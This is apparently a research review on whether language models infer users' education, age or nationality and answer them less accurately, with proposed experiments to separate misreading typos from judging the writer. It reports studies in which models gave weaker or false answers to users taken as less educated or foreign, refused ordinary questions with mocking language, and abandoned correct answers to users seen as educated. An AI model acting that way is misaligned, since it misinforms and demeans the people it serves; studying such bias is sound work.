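In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten answers to an extra question on a biology exam, "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were 17, 28 and 45 years old. Lee chose answers that contradict the stereotype. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal one, calling happiness a concept with "numerous interpretations", and the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. Each model had to match the answers to three labels that gave an age and a gender, and state its confidence.

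| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | 17-year-old's answer matched to an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-4o (from 2024) | 25% | 86% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% |

Guessing would get a third of the matches right, so the three weakest models did no better than chance, though their stated confidence was 73% to 88%. They mostly matched the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old, citing emotional maturity among their reasons. All six models did much worse when they had to estimate the teenager's age without a list of labels. Gemini did best, with an acceptable estimate in 33% of attempts, and the three weakest models never gave one.

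Small additions to the prompt changed the guesses of the better models. When Lee said the answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5 fell from 94% to 69%. A reminder that writers may adapt their style to their readers raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 63% to 84%. GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to guess in 15 sessions, sometimes on the grounds that nobody can reliably infer age from an anonymous sample.

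The error rates come from only three texts, all chosen to mislead, so they are weak evidence of how often models misjudge ordinary writers. The texts also differ in subject, and a model may have taken the hockey fan for a teenager for that reason. Lee asked the models directly, and about age rather than education. A model that guesses when asked may not guess while answering a maths question. In the study by Reusens and colleagues, GPT-4o rarely found enough evidence in short prompts to judge whether the writer was a native speaker.

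### An estimate inside the model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for an estimate of the user in the internal state of a small chat model, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education or social class. For each trait, they then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state. It calculates

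p = σ(X · θ),

where X is the internal state at the end of the conversation, θ is a list of weights learned from the conversations, and σ turns the result into a probability.

The best probe identified the user's education (some schooling, high school, or college and beyond) 96% of the time on conversations the researchers had held back from training. For that probe, they first added a line in which the chatbot began to state the user's education. A second probe, which read the state directly after the user's last message, reached 93%.

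These figures probably overstate how much the model can infer from a real person's writing style. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 check the invented conversations, and it could not determine a user's education unless the conversation stated it. The probe may have relied on such statements, or on stereotyped topics in the model-written dialogues. In a trial with 19 real people, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns. But all 19 had a degree, so a probe that always answered "college and beyond" would have been right about everyone's education.

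The researchers then changed the estimate by pushing the internal state towards a trait, such as a college education, using the method from the slang-features experiment. They used 30 questions whose answers could reasonably depend on education. GPT-4 correctly distinguished the "college" answer from the "some schooling" answer every time.

Some changes went beyond style. Llama's answer first included both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a push towards low socioeconomic status it stated that no direct flights were available. One participant noticed that lowering the education or status setting made the answers much shorter.

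Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a similar direction for expertise in three small models, Llama 3 8B and two from Google's Gemma 2 family. They took the average internal state for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." They then added remarks about the user to work-related questions. In two of the three models, "I'm a college graduate" moved the state further towards expertise than "I never attended college" did.

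Pushing the state towards expertise made the answers harder to read, and pushing it the other way made them easier. Half of the reading score was the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the American school year that a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

An answer with 10 words per sentence and 1.3 syllables per word scores about 4, and one with 20 words and 1.7 syllables scores about 12. The formula measures how hard an answer is to read, not whether it is correct. The experiment therefore shows that models adapt the difficulty of their answers to the user, but not whether they also give less accurate answers to users they take to be less educated (sandbagging).

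### The first sandbagging result

Users see only a model's answers, as *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) points out, so the model's estimate of their education matters to them only if it changes those answers. In 2022, Perez and colleagues put a biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with popular wrong answers. They reported that the models were less accurate for the "very uneducated" user, and called this sandbagging.

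The survey *AI Deception* (2023) discusses this result alongside the argument that models imitate the poor answers that follow typos in their training data. But Perez and colleagues varied the user's stated education, not the number of typos. They also reported no score without a biography, so the gap could have come from the educated biography raising accuracy rather than the less educated one lowering it. That is plausible, since attributing the answers to a "Professor Smith" raised another model's score on the same questions.

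In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) could not reproduce the drop in accuracy for less educated users on six models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They used 750 hand-checked reasoning questions from five benchmarks. The educated and uneducated user biographies each lowered accuracy by about 1%, and the models did 0.1% better for the uneducated user.

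Their design made sandbagging less likely to appear. Only one of the five benchmarks, the Cognitive Reflection Test, relies on tempting wrong answers, and the mixture formula for author inference predicts the largest drops on such questions. The models could also reason at length before answering, whereas the largest losses in later work come from a test that allowed only a choice between options.

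### Biographies before exam questions

That later work is *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024). The researchers put short biographies before 817 questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered each question with every biography and with none. The researchers told the models to reply with only one of the answer choices. The study appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2026, when all three models were several generations old.

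| | Native speaker | Non-native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| More education | Sharon, a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate | Anika, an astrophysicist from Mumbai who finds English hard |
| Less education | Jimmy, from a small Texas town, who "didn't get much schoolin'" | Alexei, from a Russian village, whose English is "not fancy" |

On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers than with no biography. On SciQ, Claude did clearly worse for the less educated users, and Llama did clearly worse only for the less educated user who was also a non-native speaker. GPT-4's drops on SciQ were small enough to be due to chance. The largest drops were for the user who was both less educated and a non-native speaker.

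The share of questions that each model refused to answer shows a similar combination.

| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Foreign, more educated | Foreign, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.6% | 3.3% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Claude refused less educated American users slightly less often than users with no biography. Less education increased refusals only when the user was also foreign. Refusals count as failures to answer correctly, so the extra refusals explain part of Claude's drop in accuracy for less educated foreign users.

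The researchers read Claude's refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users. Some refusals fit the explanation that the model infers traits of the user and adjusts its answer to them. When the prompt included no user biography, Claude answered that nuclear bombs release a larger share of their energy as heat than conventional bombs do. It refused to discuss the same question with the user described as a less educated Russian, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. In another refusal, Claude wrote that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

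Other replies look more like author inference, because Claude answered as if it were the person in the biography. When asked how to beat inflation, it wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". Claude seems to have treated the first-person biography as the start of a text by that person and continued it, a confusion of speakers that assistant training should prevent. In still other replies, Claude gave the right answer in mock broken English, which is offensive but echoes the user's style and keeps the facts right.

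Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest several causes but tested none of them. The training data may contain the prejudice that many native speakers hold against foreign accents. Human raters who know little about a topic may have preferred answers that confirmed what they already believed. Post-training may also have taught models to avoid answering users they might mislead.

### Changing only the education

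Jimmy and Sharon differ in more than their schooling. One fixes cars in a small town and writes in dialect, while the other plays the violin in Boston. The researchers acknowledge that these biographies are caricatures, so they wrote two more pairs, one American and one Iranian. The people in each pair differed in education, but their hobbies and other details were identical and the wording was very similar. The table gives accuracy.

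| Model and test | No biography | American, more / less educated | Iranian, more / less educated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0% | 79.9 / 79.1% | 80.4 / 80.2% |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2% | 95.4 / 96.2% | 96.0 / 95.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2% | 76.5 / 74.1% | 77.4 / 66.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6% | 94.1 / 91.7% | 94.8 / 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 48.5 / 45.7% | 48.4 / 50.1% |
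| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7% | 67.4 / 74.3% | 77.0 / 66.0% |

GPT-4 showed no significant difference on either test, so its earlier drops in accuracy on TruthfulQA probably came from other features of the biographies, such as the dialect or the village.

Claude did worse for the less educated user in all four comparisons, but the size of the drop depended heavily on nationality. For the American user, less schooling lowered the score by about 2.4 points on each test. For the Iranian user, it lowered the score by 11 points on TruthfulQA and 25.5 on SciQ. If Claude were responding only to education, the drops would have been similar for both users.

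Llama's results don't fit the idea that it gives worse answers to users it takes to be less educated. Every biography lowered its SciQ score by 12 to 23 points, and the more educated American got worse answers than the less educated one. On TruthfulQA, every biography raised its score. A small model may simply answer science questions less accurately when an unrelated paragraph comes first.

In a separate experiment with biographies based on those of real PhD students, Claude scored up to 6 points lower on TruthfulQA for Iranian students than with no biography, and up to 4 points higher for Chinese students. All the students were highly educated, so this again suggests that Claude reacted to more than education level.

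### When the user says the model is wrong

A model can also fail educated users by deferring to them too readily. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, an online post, reports an experiment with the same Llama 2 model and kind of steering that Chen and colleagues used. In each of 1,000 conversations, the model had solved a school maths problem correctly, and the user then insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason. The experimenter pushed the model's internal estimate of the user's education towards or away from college. As a control, the experimenter pushed the model's internal state equally hard in a random direction. In a follow-up pilot, the model was wrong and the user was right.

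| Push | Model gave up its correct answer | Model accepted a valid correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% |
| Towards "educated" | 97% | 99.5% |
| Towards "uneducated" | 39% | 64% |
| Random direction | unchanged | 85% |

In the first experiment, the user the model took to be uneducated was better off, but in the second, that user had a harder time getting a valid correction accepted.

Which treatment is better depends on how often the user is right. If q is the probability that a user who objects is right, the conversation ends on the correct answer with probability

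P = q × (valid corrections accepted) + (1 − q) × (correct answers kept).

If the user's own answer is right with probability q, the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.995q + 0.03(1 − q) to the "educated" user and 0.64q + 0.61(1 − q) to the "uneducated" one. The two are equal when q is about 0.62. Below that, the "educated" user is worse off, because the model nearly always gives back the answer they insisted on, while the "uneducated" user gets the correct answer 61% to 64% of the time whatever they say.

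One commenter defended this behaviour, arguing that a coding assistant should presumably yield more readily to a skilled programmer than to a beginner. The experimenter replied that the user had offered no argument and that anyone can check arithmetic. Llama did not seem to check, since its replies were shortest in the condition where it conceded most often. Another commenter said that better systems, such as Claude Opus 5, do re-check when challenged. The experiment tested only one weak model from 2023 on one kind of task. The push may also have changed more than the model's estimate of schooling, for example by making it readier to agree in general.

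### A biography and a hint

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely introduce themselves before asking a science question. But they note that ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about a user and brings them into later conversations, gives the model something like a biography. In the mixture formula, a biography makes it almost certain which type of person is asking, while a typo only changes how likely each type is.

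Studies of other traits suggest that it matters whether users state a trait or only show it in their writing. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) had two open models complete sentences from Wikipedia. In some prompts, the user said that they were a Black, White or Singaporean man. Other prompts had no biography, and the instruction was in African American English, Singaporean English or Standard English. Only Gemma 3 12B ever failed to complete the sentence, usually by asking for the full prompt. It failed in 1,478 of about 6,600 replies to prompts with a biography, and in 227 of about 6,600 replies to prompts without one.

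Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training makes models respond to explicit words about identity but not to the same identity signalled by dialect. Gemma evaded the task most often when the biography described a Black user, but the other two biographies also led to many evasions, so most of the gap comes from including any biography. The biographies included the phrase "I need help with this", which may have made the model reply as if in a conversation. Without a biography, African American English led to 116 evasions and Standard English to 95, so dialect alone made little difference.

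Longer exposure to a person's writing may have more effect. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed each of 8,011 real chatbot conversations by 1,396 people before questions with a yes-or-no answer or a number. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave measurably different answers depending on the earlier user's race, gender or age, on more than half the questions in some subjects. But with so many conversations, even tiny differences count as statistically significant. The largest average gap in recommended salaries was just over $400.

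Kearney and colleagues recorded users' education, but the strongest effects they single out were for other traits, such as age, religion and region of birth. They measured whether answers were consistent across groups, not whether the answers were correct. They also did not separate the effects of writing style from those of content. Some users may have stated who they were, and people of different ages talk about different things.

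The most direct evidence on a 2026 model comes from Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFTLENS*. They put single facts about the user, including education, before 422 questions that have no one right answer and don't depend on who is asking. Another model then labelled each step of the reply by the kind of value it appealed to, such as protecting people from harm or personal feeling. The drift between a reply with the added fact and one without it is

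drift = (fewest mismatched labels when the two sequences are aligned) / (length of the longer sequence).

If a reply's three steps are protective, practical and practical, and the added fact changes them to protective, personal and personal, two of the three steps differ and the drift is 0.67.

Stating the user's education shifted the reasoning of all four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, though by less than most of the other nine traits did. Adding filler words, extra spaces or stray punctuation caused no significant shift in the two models for which Fang and colleagues report this test. This suggests that current models react much more to a stated fact about a person than to untidy typing, although the test did not include misspellings. The questions have no correct answers, so a shift does not by itself mean worse advice, but Fang and colleagues also report that people found the affected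 replies less helpful.

None of these newer studies repeats the test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, so it is unclear whether the accuracy losses they found in Claude 3 Opus persist in later Claude models. The closest test is by Xu and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four other models gave slightly less complete answers to plainly worded medical questions.

### When adapting is good service

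A chatbot that ignored what its users know would serve many of them badly. *KnowSim* (2026) tests nine assistants on simulated users who learn during the conversation. Users with intermediate knowledge already knew 68% of the pieces of information they were given well. By that measure, the assistants adapt too little to what users know.

Some developers want to estimate a user's expertise. *ExPerT* (2026) describes a system that classes users as novice, intermediate, proficient or expert from what they ask and how they type, then adjusts its answers to match. The traits it lists for novices include asking vague or unfocused questions, so an expert writing in a hurry could be classed as a novice and get a beginner's answer.

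Adapting an explanation to a student goes wrong when the model relies on the student's background, which is a poor guide to which explanation they need. In *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), four models chose or wrote explanations of mathematics and science problems for students with different backgrounds. The difficulty of the explanations differed significantly in 209 of 928 comparisons between student profiles. A student who gets an easier explanation may never learn that a fuller one was available.

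Adapting an answer to a user's apparent education does harm when it changes the facts as well as the wording. Shorter sentences can help someone who left school early. But if a model assumes a user is from a lower social class and therefore tells them that direct flights do not exist, the statement is false whatever the intention. The biographies that lowered Claude's score on SciQ changed the content of its answers, because a science question with fixed answer options leaves no wording to simplify.

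Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that displayed the model's guesses about users beside the chat and let them change any guess and have the answer rewritten. The model took one man for a woman and suggested dresses, when he would have welcomed suggestions for men. A woman got better answers after she set her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the better setting "didn't actually match my profile". On a seven-point scale, participants rated their wish to see the model's guesses at 6.1 and their wish to control them at 6.0.

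## Can experiments tell a judgement about the writer from plain misreading?

Experiments can tell a judgement about the writer from misreading if they vary the damage to a question separately from the evidence about its writer. Few researchers have done this with typos. In the studies that come closest, misreading is mostly the better explanation when a prompt only looks untidy, and there is evidence of a judgement about the writer mainly when the prompt states who the writer is.

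### Why a lower score decides nothing

Suppose a model answers 80% of clean questions correctly and 75% of misspelt ones. The drop could come from misreading, because typos obscure some of the words, or from a judgement about the writer, because typos are evidence of carelessness or poor education.

Part of the drop in accuracy may come from neither a judgement about the writer nor misreading. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) ran five open chat models twice on the same clean questions, and 7.5% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Typos can also change an answer's format, which is how they seemed to improve Claude Haiku's accuracy in *Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up*. A model may also have memorised a well-known question and recall the answer less easily when the wording changes. Hu and colleagues tested this with six versions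 of the questions that imitate speech or the output of dictation software. On average, these lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on GSM8K, a widely published set of school maths problems, and by 7.1 points on newly written problems in the same style. Memory could therefore explain about a fifth of the loss on GSM8K.

How the loss grows with the number of typos is more informative. In the invented example of careful and careless writers, a misspelt prompt raised the probability of a careless writer from 30% to 77%. A second, equally strong sign would raise it to 96%, leaving little room for later signs to raise it further. If models judge the writer, the first few typos should therefore cause most of the loss. If they misread the prompt, most of the loss should come from later typos, because the context can repair a few damaged words but not many.

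Hu and colleagues added typos to between 6% and 100% of the words. Accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words had typos, then fell. On GSM8K it dropped by 30 to 40 points once every word had a typo. Putting three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much harm as putting one error in each of 50%. The total number of errors is similar, and someone who misspells half their words looks more careless than someone who misspells a fifth, so the harm seems to depend on whether each word stays readable rather than on how careless the writer looks.

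### Six tests and their predictions

| Test | If the model misreads the text | If the model judges the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that suggest little schooling, such as "could of", against random typos that make the text equally unexpected | Similar losses | Larger loss from "could of" |
| Typos in an irrelevant sentence against typos in the question | Loss mainly from typos in the question | Similar losses |
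| An innocent reason for the errors, such as a broken keyboard | Loss stays | Loss shrinks |
| A corrected question beside other signs of a weak writer | Loss disappears | Loss remains |
| Base and chat versions of one model | Similar losses | Base version loses more, unless the chat version judges the user instead |
| Changing the model's internal estimate of the user while the text stays misspelt | Loss stays | Loss shrinks as the estimate improves |

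Both causes can operate at once, so a good experiment measures the size of each.

### Dividing a loss between the two causes

Imagine a chat in which a user sends an opening message and then a question. The researchers make each of them either tidy or misspelt. In every version, the prompt also says that a software fault may have scrambled letters in the question, so errors there reveal little about the user. With invented numbers, the accuracies might be:

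| | Tidy opening message | Misspelt opening message |
|---|---|---|
| Clean question | a = 80% | b = 78% |
| Misspelt question | c = 74% | d = 71% |

The effect of damage to the question is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of the apparent writer is the average difference between the columns:

misreading = ½[(a − c) + (b − d)] = ½(6 + 7) = 6.5 points

judgement = ½[(a − b) + (c − d)] = ½(2 + 3) = 2.5 points

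The two add up to 9 points, the whole loss from a to d. Misreading accounts for 72% of it and judgement for 28%. On their own, the two faults cause losses of 6 and 2 points. Their combined loss is one point more than the sum, and the averaging splits that extra point equally between them.

Such a test needs many questions. If a tenth of the answers switch between right and wrong from one cell to another, the margin of error on each effect is roughly 3 points with 200 questions and 1.4 with 1,000. The smaller test could miss the 2.5-point effect.

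Reusens and colleagues gave prompts by native and non-native speakers both true and false labels. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 88% on native writing labelled native and 63% on the same writing labelled non-native. On non-native writing, it scored 87% and 63%. On average, the label changed Sonnet's score by 24.5 points and the writing changed it by 0.5. For GPT-4o, the label made no difference on average and the writing made a difference of one point. Sonnet answered some prompts labelled non-native in languages other than English, so the result shows that a belief about the writer can make an answer worse, but not that Sonnet held back knowledge. The non-native writers were also mostly advanced speakers, so their prompts contained few errors that a model could misread.

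### Errors that suggest little schooling

Many readers see "could of" instead of "could have" as a sign of poor schooling, though both words are correctly spelt and the meaning is clear. A fair test of whether a model judges the writer would compare "could of" with random typos that raise the text's perplexity (how unexpected the text is to the model) by the same amount. Tsuji and colleagues used similar logic when they compared a typo with a correctly spelt word split into as many tokens. No published study seems to have compared "could of" with typos matched for perplexity.

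Lin and colleagues came close to separating the two in a study of dialect. Two models did worse on African American English than on misspelt text of similar perplexity, which might suggest a judgement about the speaker, but other results point towards misreading. When a program inserted the dialect's grammatical features, which also identify the speaker, it lowered performance less than rewrites by people did. GPT-4o's losses were also more closely linked to everyday phrases than to textbook features of the dialect. Such phrases can hide a technical instruction; in one task, "wrap it up" replaced "encode the answer".

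*Disentangling Writing-Style Bias in LLMs* includes "could of" among the 30 pairs of commonly confused words it tests. The researchers combined up to seven of these confusions with random typos in up to 20% of the words, and rewrote the prompts at four levels of formality. Four small commercial models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 1,440 versions of requests for advice on graduate schools, and also questions from three benchmarks.

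The heaviest typos lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points on GSM8K and 0.4 on the other two benchmarks. The heaviest word confusions lowered it by at most 0.3 points, and no effect of word confusions was statistically significant. Word confusions, which are associated with poor schooling, therefore did no more harm than random typos. However, the researchers did not match the two kinds of error for perplexity, many questions had fewer than two words that could be confused, and the models solved nearly all the GSM8K problems, so there was little loss to explain.

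When the models gave advice, the heaviest typos shortened replies by about 27 words and the heaviest confusions by 13. Both made the tone slightly more encouraging, by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale, but neither changed how many schools the models named or how specific the advice was. Misreading a word would not obviously make a reply warmer, so the models may have been responding to the writer or echoing a casual style.

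Formal writing did not lead to better advice either. The most formal prompts got vaguer replies than the simplest, with 1.3 fewer named schools, whereas a model that favours educated users should have done the opposite. The number of schools was lower only after adjusting for the formal prompts' greater length, and was slightly higher without that adjustment.

The prompt changes that Hu and colleagues tested differ in what they suggest about the writer, though the study was not designed to test judgements about writers. The table gives the loss averaged over six benchmarks.

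| Change to the question | What it might suggest about the writer | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Letters replaced at random | Little, since people usually hit nearby keys | 3.6 |
| Letters replaced by neighbouring keys | Hasty typing | 3.1 |
| No capitals or punctuation | Carelessness | 1.8 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | Hasty typing | 1.6 |
| Words replaced by soundalikes | Weak spelling | 0.3 |
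| Articles and prepositions missing | Limited English, or haste | 0.2 |

The changes that reveal most about the writer's education did the least harm. Each question had at most three soundalikes, which may have been too few to matter. The effect of missing capitals and punctuation is harder to explain by misreading, since every word remains legible, but removing a capital can change a token. Extra spaces can also change answers, though they reveal almost nothing about the writer.

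Across 18 kinds of change, the number of points lost depended mainly on how many of the question's original tokens survived (correlation 0.79), while the share of new tokens mattered little (−0.28). A version compressed into terse textbook wording kept only 52% of the original tokens and lost 15.3 points, though the compression sometimes changed the question's meaning. A low opinion of the writer can't easily explain why this tidy version lost far more points than versions with clumsy grammar.

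### Errors outside the question

If typos lower the model's opinion of the writer, they should do so wherever they appear, so an experiment can put them in a sentence that is irrelevant to the question. The clean version must include the same sentence without typos, because extra text can lower accuracy by itself. The Decoder, a news site, describes a study by MIT researchers in which irrelevant information reduced the number of correct answers to simple maths problems by 56% on average.

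Zhu and colleagues ran this comparison. Typos lowered the score by 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant sentence and by 21 when they were in a passage that the solution needed. If the typos in both places give the same evidence about the writer, a judgement about the writer explains at most 2.5 of the 21 points, about an eighth. Some of the 21 points came from altered numbers, which change the problem itself. The model may also have given little weight to the irrelevant sentence, and so to the evidence in it about the writer. Even so, this is the clearest result on misspelt questions, and it favours misreading.

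### An innocent reason for the errors

An experiment could add "Sorry for the typos, my keyboard is broken" to prompts that contain typos. The question would be just as hard to read, but its errors would be weaker evidence of the user's education. If accuracy recovered, that would suggest the model had been judging the writer rather than misreading the question. No published study seems to have tried this.

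The explanation for the typos must not help the model read the text. "My S key is broken" reveals which letter to restore, whereas a general complaint about the keyboard does not. A control prompt would need an equally long sentence that doesn't explain the typos, such as "Sorry for the delay, I was at lunch", because adding any sentence can change some answers.

The excuse might also fail to change the model's estimate of the user. *Reading Between the Prompts* reports that models inferred users' demographic groups from stereotyped cues and, for some groups, kept that inference even after the user stated a different identity. If an excuse made no difference to the answer, researchers would therefore need to check whether it had changed the model's estimate of the user.

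Some models recognise typos as accidents. Lou and Shin told GPT-4.1 nano to answer law questions with only the letter of its choice, but it began several answers with "Likely a typo...". A model can notice an error and still form an opinion of the person who made it, but calling the error a typo already gives it an innocent explanation.

### A clean question from a weak writer

The reverse experiment corrects the question but leaves other evidence that the writer is careless or uneducated, so the model has nothing to misread. Poole-Dayan and colleagues placed biographies before correctly written exam questions. All three models they tested did worse on at least one test when the biography described a less educated person or a non-native speaker, and Claude 3 Opus still did worse when only the education changed. This shows that at least one 2024 chat model could give worse answers because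 of who seemed to be asking.

But a biography gives the model more direct information about the writer than a typo does. A closer test would ask a clean question after a badly spelt message. Kearney and colleagues did something similar with real conversations, but they didn't check whether the answers were right or separate the effect of spelling from that of subject matter.

OpenAI's experiment with Codex comes closer to telling a judgement about the writer from misreading, because faulty examples lowered success on programming problems that were themselves intact. But Codex was continuing a file that one author might have written throughout, whereas a chat model is answering someone else.

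### Base and chat versions

Zhao and colleagues found that typos often cost chat versions at least as many points as base versions, which is evidence against the model's inferences about the writer being the main cause.

This comparison cannot separate misreading from judging the user, since either could lower a chat model's accuracy. The chat versions also started from higher scores, so they had more accuracy to lose. Comparing the versions only on questions that both answer correctly without typos would remove that difference. Putting the typos in an irrelevant sentence would then show whether either version responds to the writer.

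### Changing the model's estimate of the user

Researchers can also keep the prompt the same and change the model's internal estimate of who wrote it. Chen and colleagues did this with Llama 2. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* reports that raising the same model's estimate of the user's education made it give up correct answers more often. An internal estimate of the user can therefore change the facts in an answer, at least in a weak model from 2023.

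To connect that to typos, an experiment would need three steps:

1. Give the model clean and misspelt copies of each question, and measure whether the typos lower its estimate of the user's education.
2. Push the estimate for the misspelt copies back to its value for the clean ones, and see how much accuracy returns.
3. Repeat with an equally strong push in a random direction, to see whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

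No published study seems to have carried out these steps on misspelt questions. If typos did not change the estimate at all, but a user's stated education did, that would be strong evidence against user inference.

*Reading Between the Prompts* shows that the second step is feasible. Pushing the models' internal state towards users' stated identity reduced the effect of the stereotyped cues. However, those cues were not spelling mistakes, and the study examined how models personalised their answers rather than their accuracy on exam questions.

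### Correcting the text first

A gain in accuracy after typos are corrected is little evidence of misreading if the model sees only the corrected question, because correction removes both the damaged words and the signs of a careless writer. In *Active typo correction outperforms passive typo correction in GPT-3.5*, the experimenter put each corrected question into a fresh prompt, so either misreading or a judgement about the writer could explain the gain.

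Failed corrections are better evidence. The account of that experiment suggests that a model mostly ignores a hopelessly garbled word, but has to guess at it when told to correct the question. A wrong guess adds false information, so the corrected question looks tidier but gets worse answers. A spell-checker can have the same effect. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) compares a dictionary-based checker with a method in which a language model uses context to repair the question, then guides the later reasoning. The model-based method did consistently better. On one set of simple maths problems, the dictionary-based checker sometimes led to lower accuracy than no correction, because it replaced important terms with unrelated words. If models were mainly judging the writer's spelling, a neatly spelt question should have helped even when a few words were wrong.

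Hu and colleagues found something similar with casual speech. Rewriting questions to imitate speech lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. Deleting every "um" and "like", the most obvious signs of a casual speaker, recovered none of that loss, since the rambling sentences remained. Adding such fillers to a clean written question did lower accuracy by 2.6 points, so they do some harm on their own.

A better test would have the model correct the question and then answer it in the same conversation, with the original still visible. Accuracy should recover if the model had only misread the question, but some loss should remain if it was judging the writer. Lin and colleagues tried this with dialect and found that restating the problem in Standard English recovered only part of the loss. The remaining loss could come from a judgement about the speaker or from mistakes in the restatement. The answers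 were also longer, so they cost more to produce.

Some models can do the repair while reasoning. Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 164 GSM8K problems both with and without reasoning.

| Change to the question | Points lost, reasoning off | Points lost, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Letters replaced at random | 7.3 | None |
| Letters replaced by neighbouring keys | 6.8 | 1.8 |
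| Casual speech | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Compressed wording | 27.0 | 33.5 |

The recovery from typos fits both explanations, because a model's own competent reasoning could also weaken an assumption that a careless person is writing the text. But then reasoning should have helped with casual speech too. A simpler explanation is that reasoning can work out a misspelt word but cannot restore information that a rewrite has removed. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning succeeds when the original tokens survive, but replacing a letter usually breaks a token, and reasoning eliminated the losses from replaced letters. The test is also small, and in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, typos hurt GPT-5.4 slightly more with reasoning on.

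### Telling the model what to ignore

An instruction to ignore irrelevant details cannot restore a damaged word, so if it reduced the effect of misspellings, that would suggest the model was judging the writer rather than misreading the question. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tested such an instruction on differences in social status. They gave six leading models of late 2025 two epilepsy cases, each with a rich and a poor version of the patient. In the diagnosis case, the patient was either a male banker from Texas or an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes, with the same symptoms and test results. The instruction asked for the best answer "after all irrelevant facts are removed".

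| Case | Without the instruction: rich / poor patient | With it: rich / poor patient |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 58 / 13% correct | 68 / 42% correct |
| Treatment | 63 / 38% correct | 67 / 58% correct |

The gap narrowed from 45 to 27 points for diagnosis and from 25 to 8 for treatment, but individual models responded very differently. Gemini 3 Pro went from never diagnosing the poor patient correctly to always doing so, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 30% to 0% for her and stayed at 100% for the banker. Accuracy also rose for the rich patients, so some of the benefit probably came from making models reconsider the case. Each model answered each version only ten times. The patients differed in sex and origin as well as wealth, so the results don't show which detail mattered.

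The study shows that an instruction can reduce the influence of stated facts about a person, but its cases were neatly written. The nearest result for typos comes from Zhu and colleagues, who found that warning models about possible errors lowered accuracy in all four conditions they tried. But their warning was about the text, not the writer. An instruction such as "the user's spelling is not evidence of their ability" would be a better test, and no published study seems to have tried one.

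### Training on untidy text

Training on misspelt questions paired with good answers might teach a model to read misspelt words, or teach it that the assistant should stay competent when the user writes badly. If it has learned to stay competent, the training should also help it with slang and bad grammar, whereas learning to read misspelt words should help mainly with typos and similar damage to words.

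Hu and colleagues tried a light version of such training on Llama-3.1-8B, using questions rewritten as speech. They collected the model's own correct answers to clean questions and trained it to give the same answers to the altered versions. They changed only a small set of added parameters, which takes less computation than retraining the whole model. The table gives accuracy in percent on altered versions held out of training.

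| | Clean | Casual speech | Prepared talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.9 | 57.2 | 60.2 |
| Stronger training | 58.0 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Lighter training | 60.3 | 56.5 | 58.5 |

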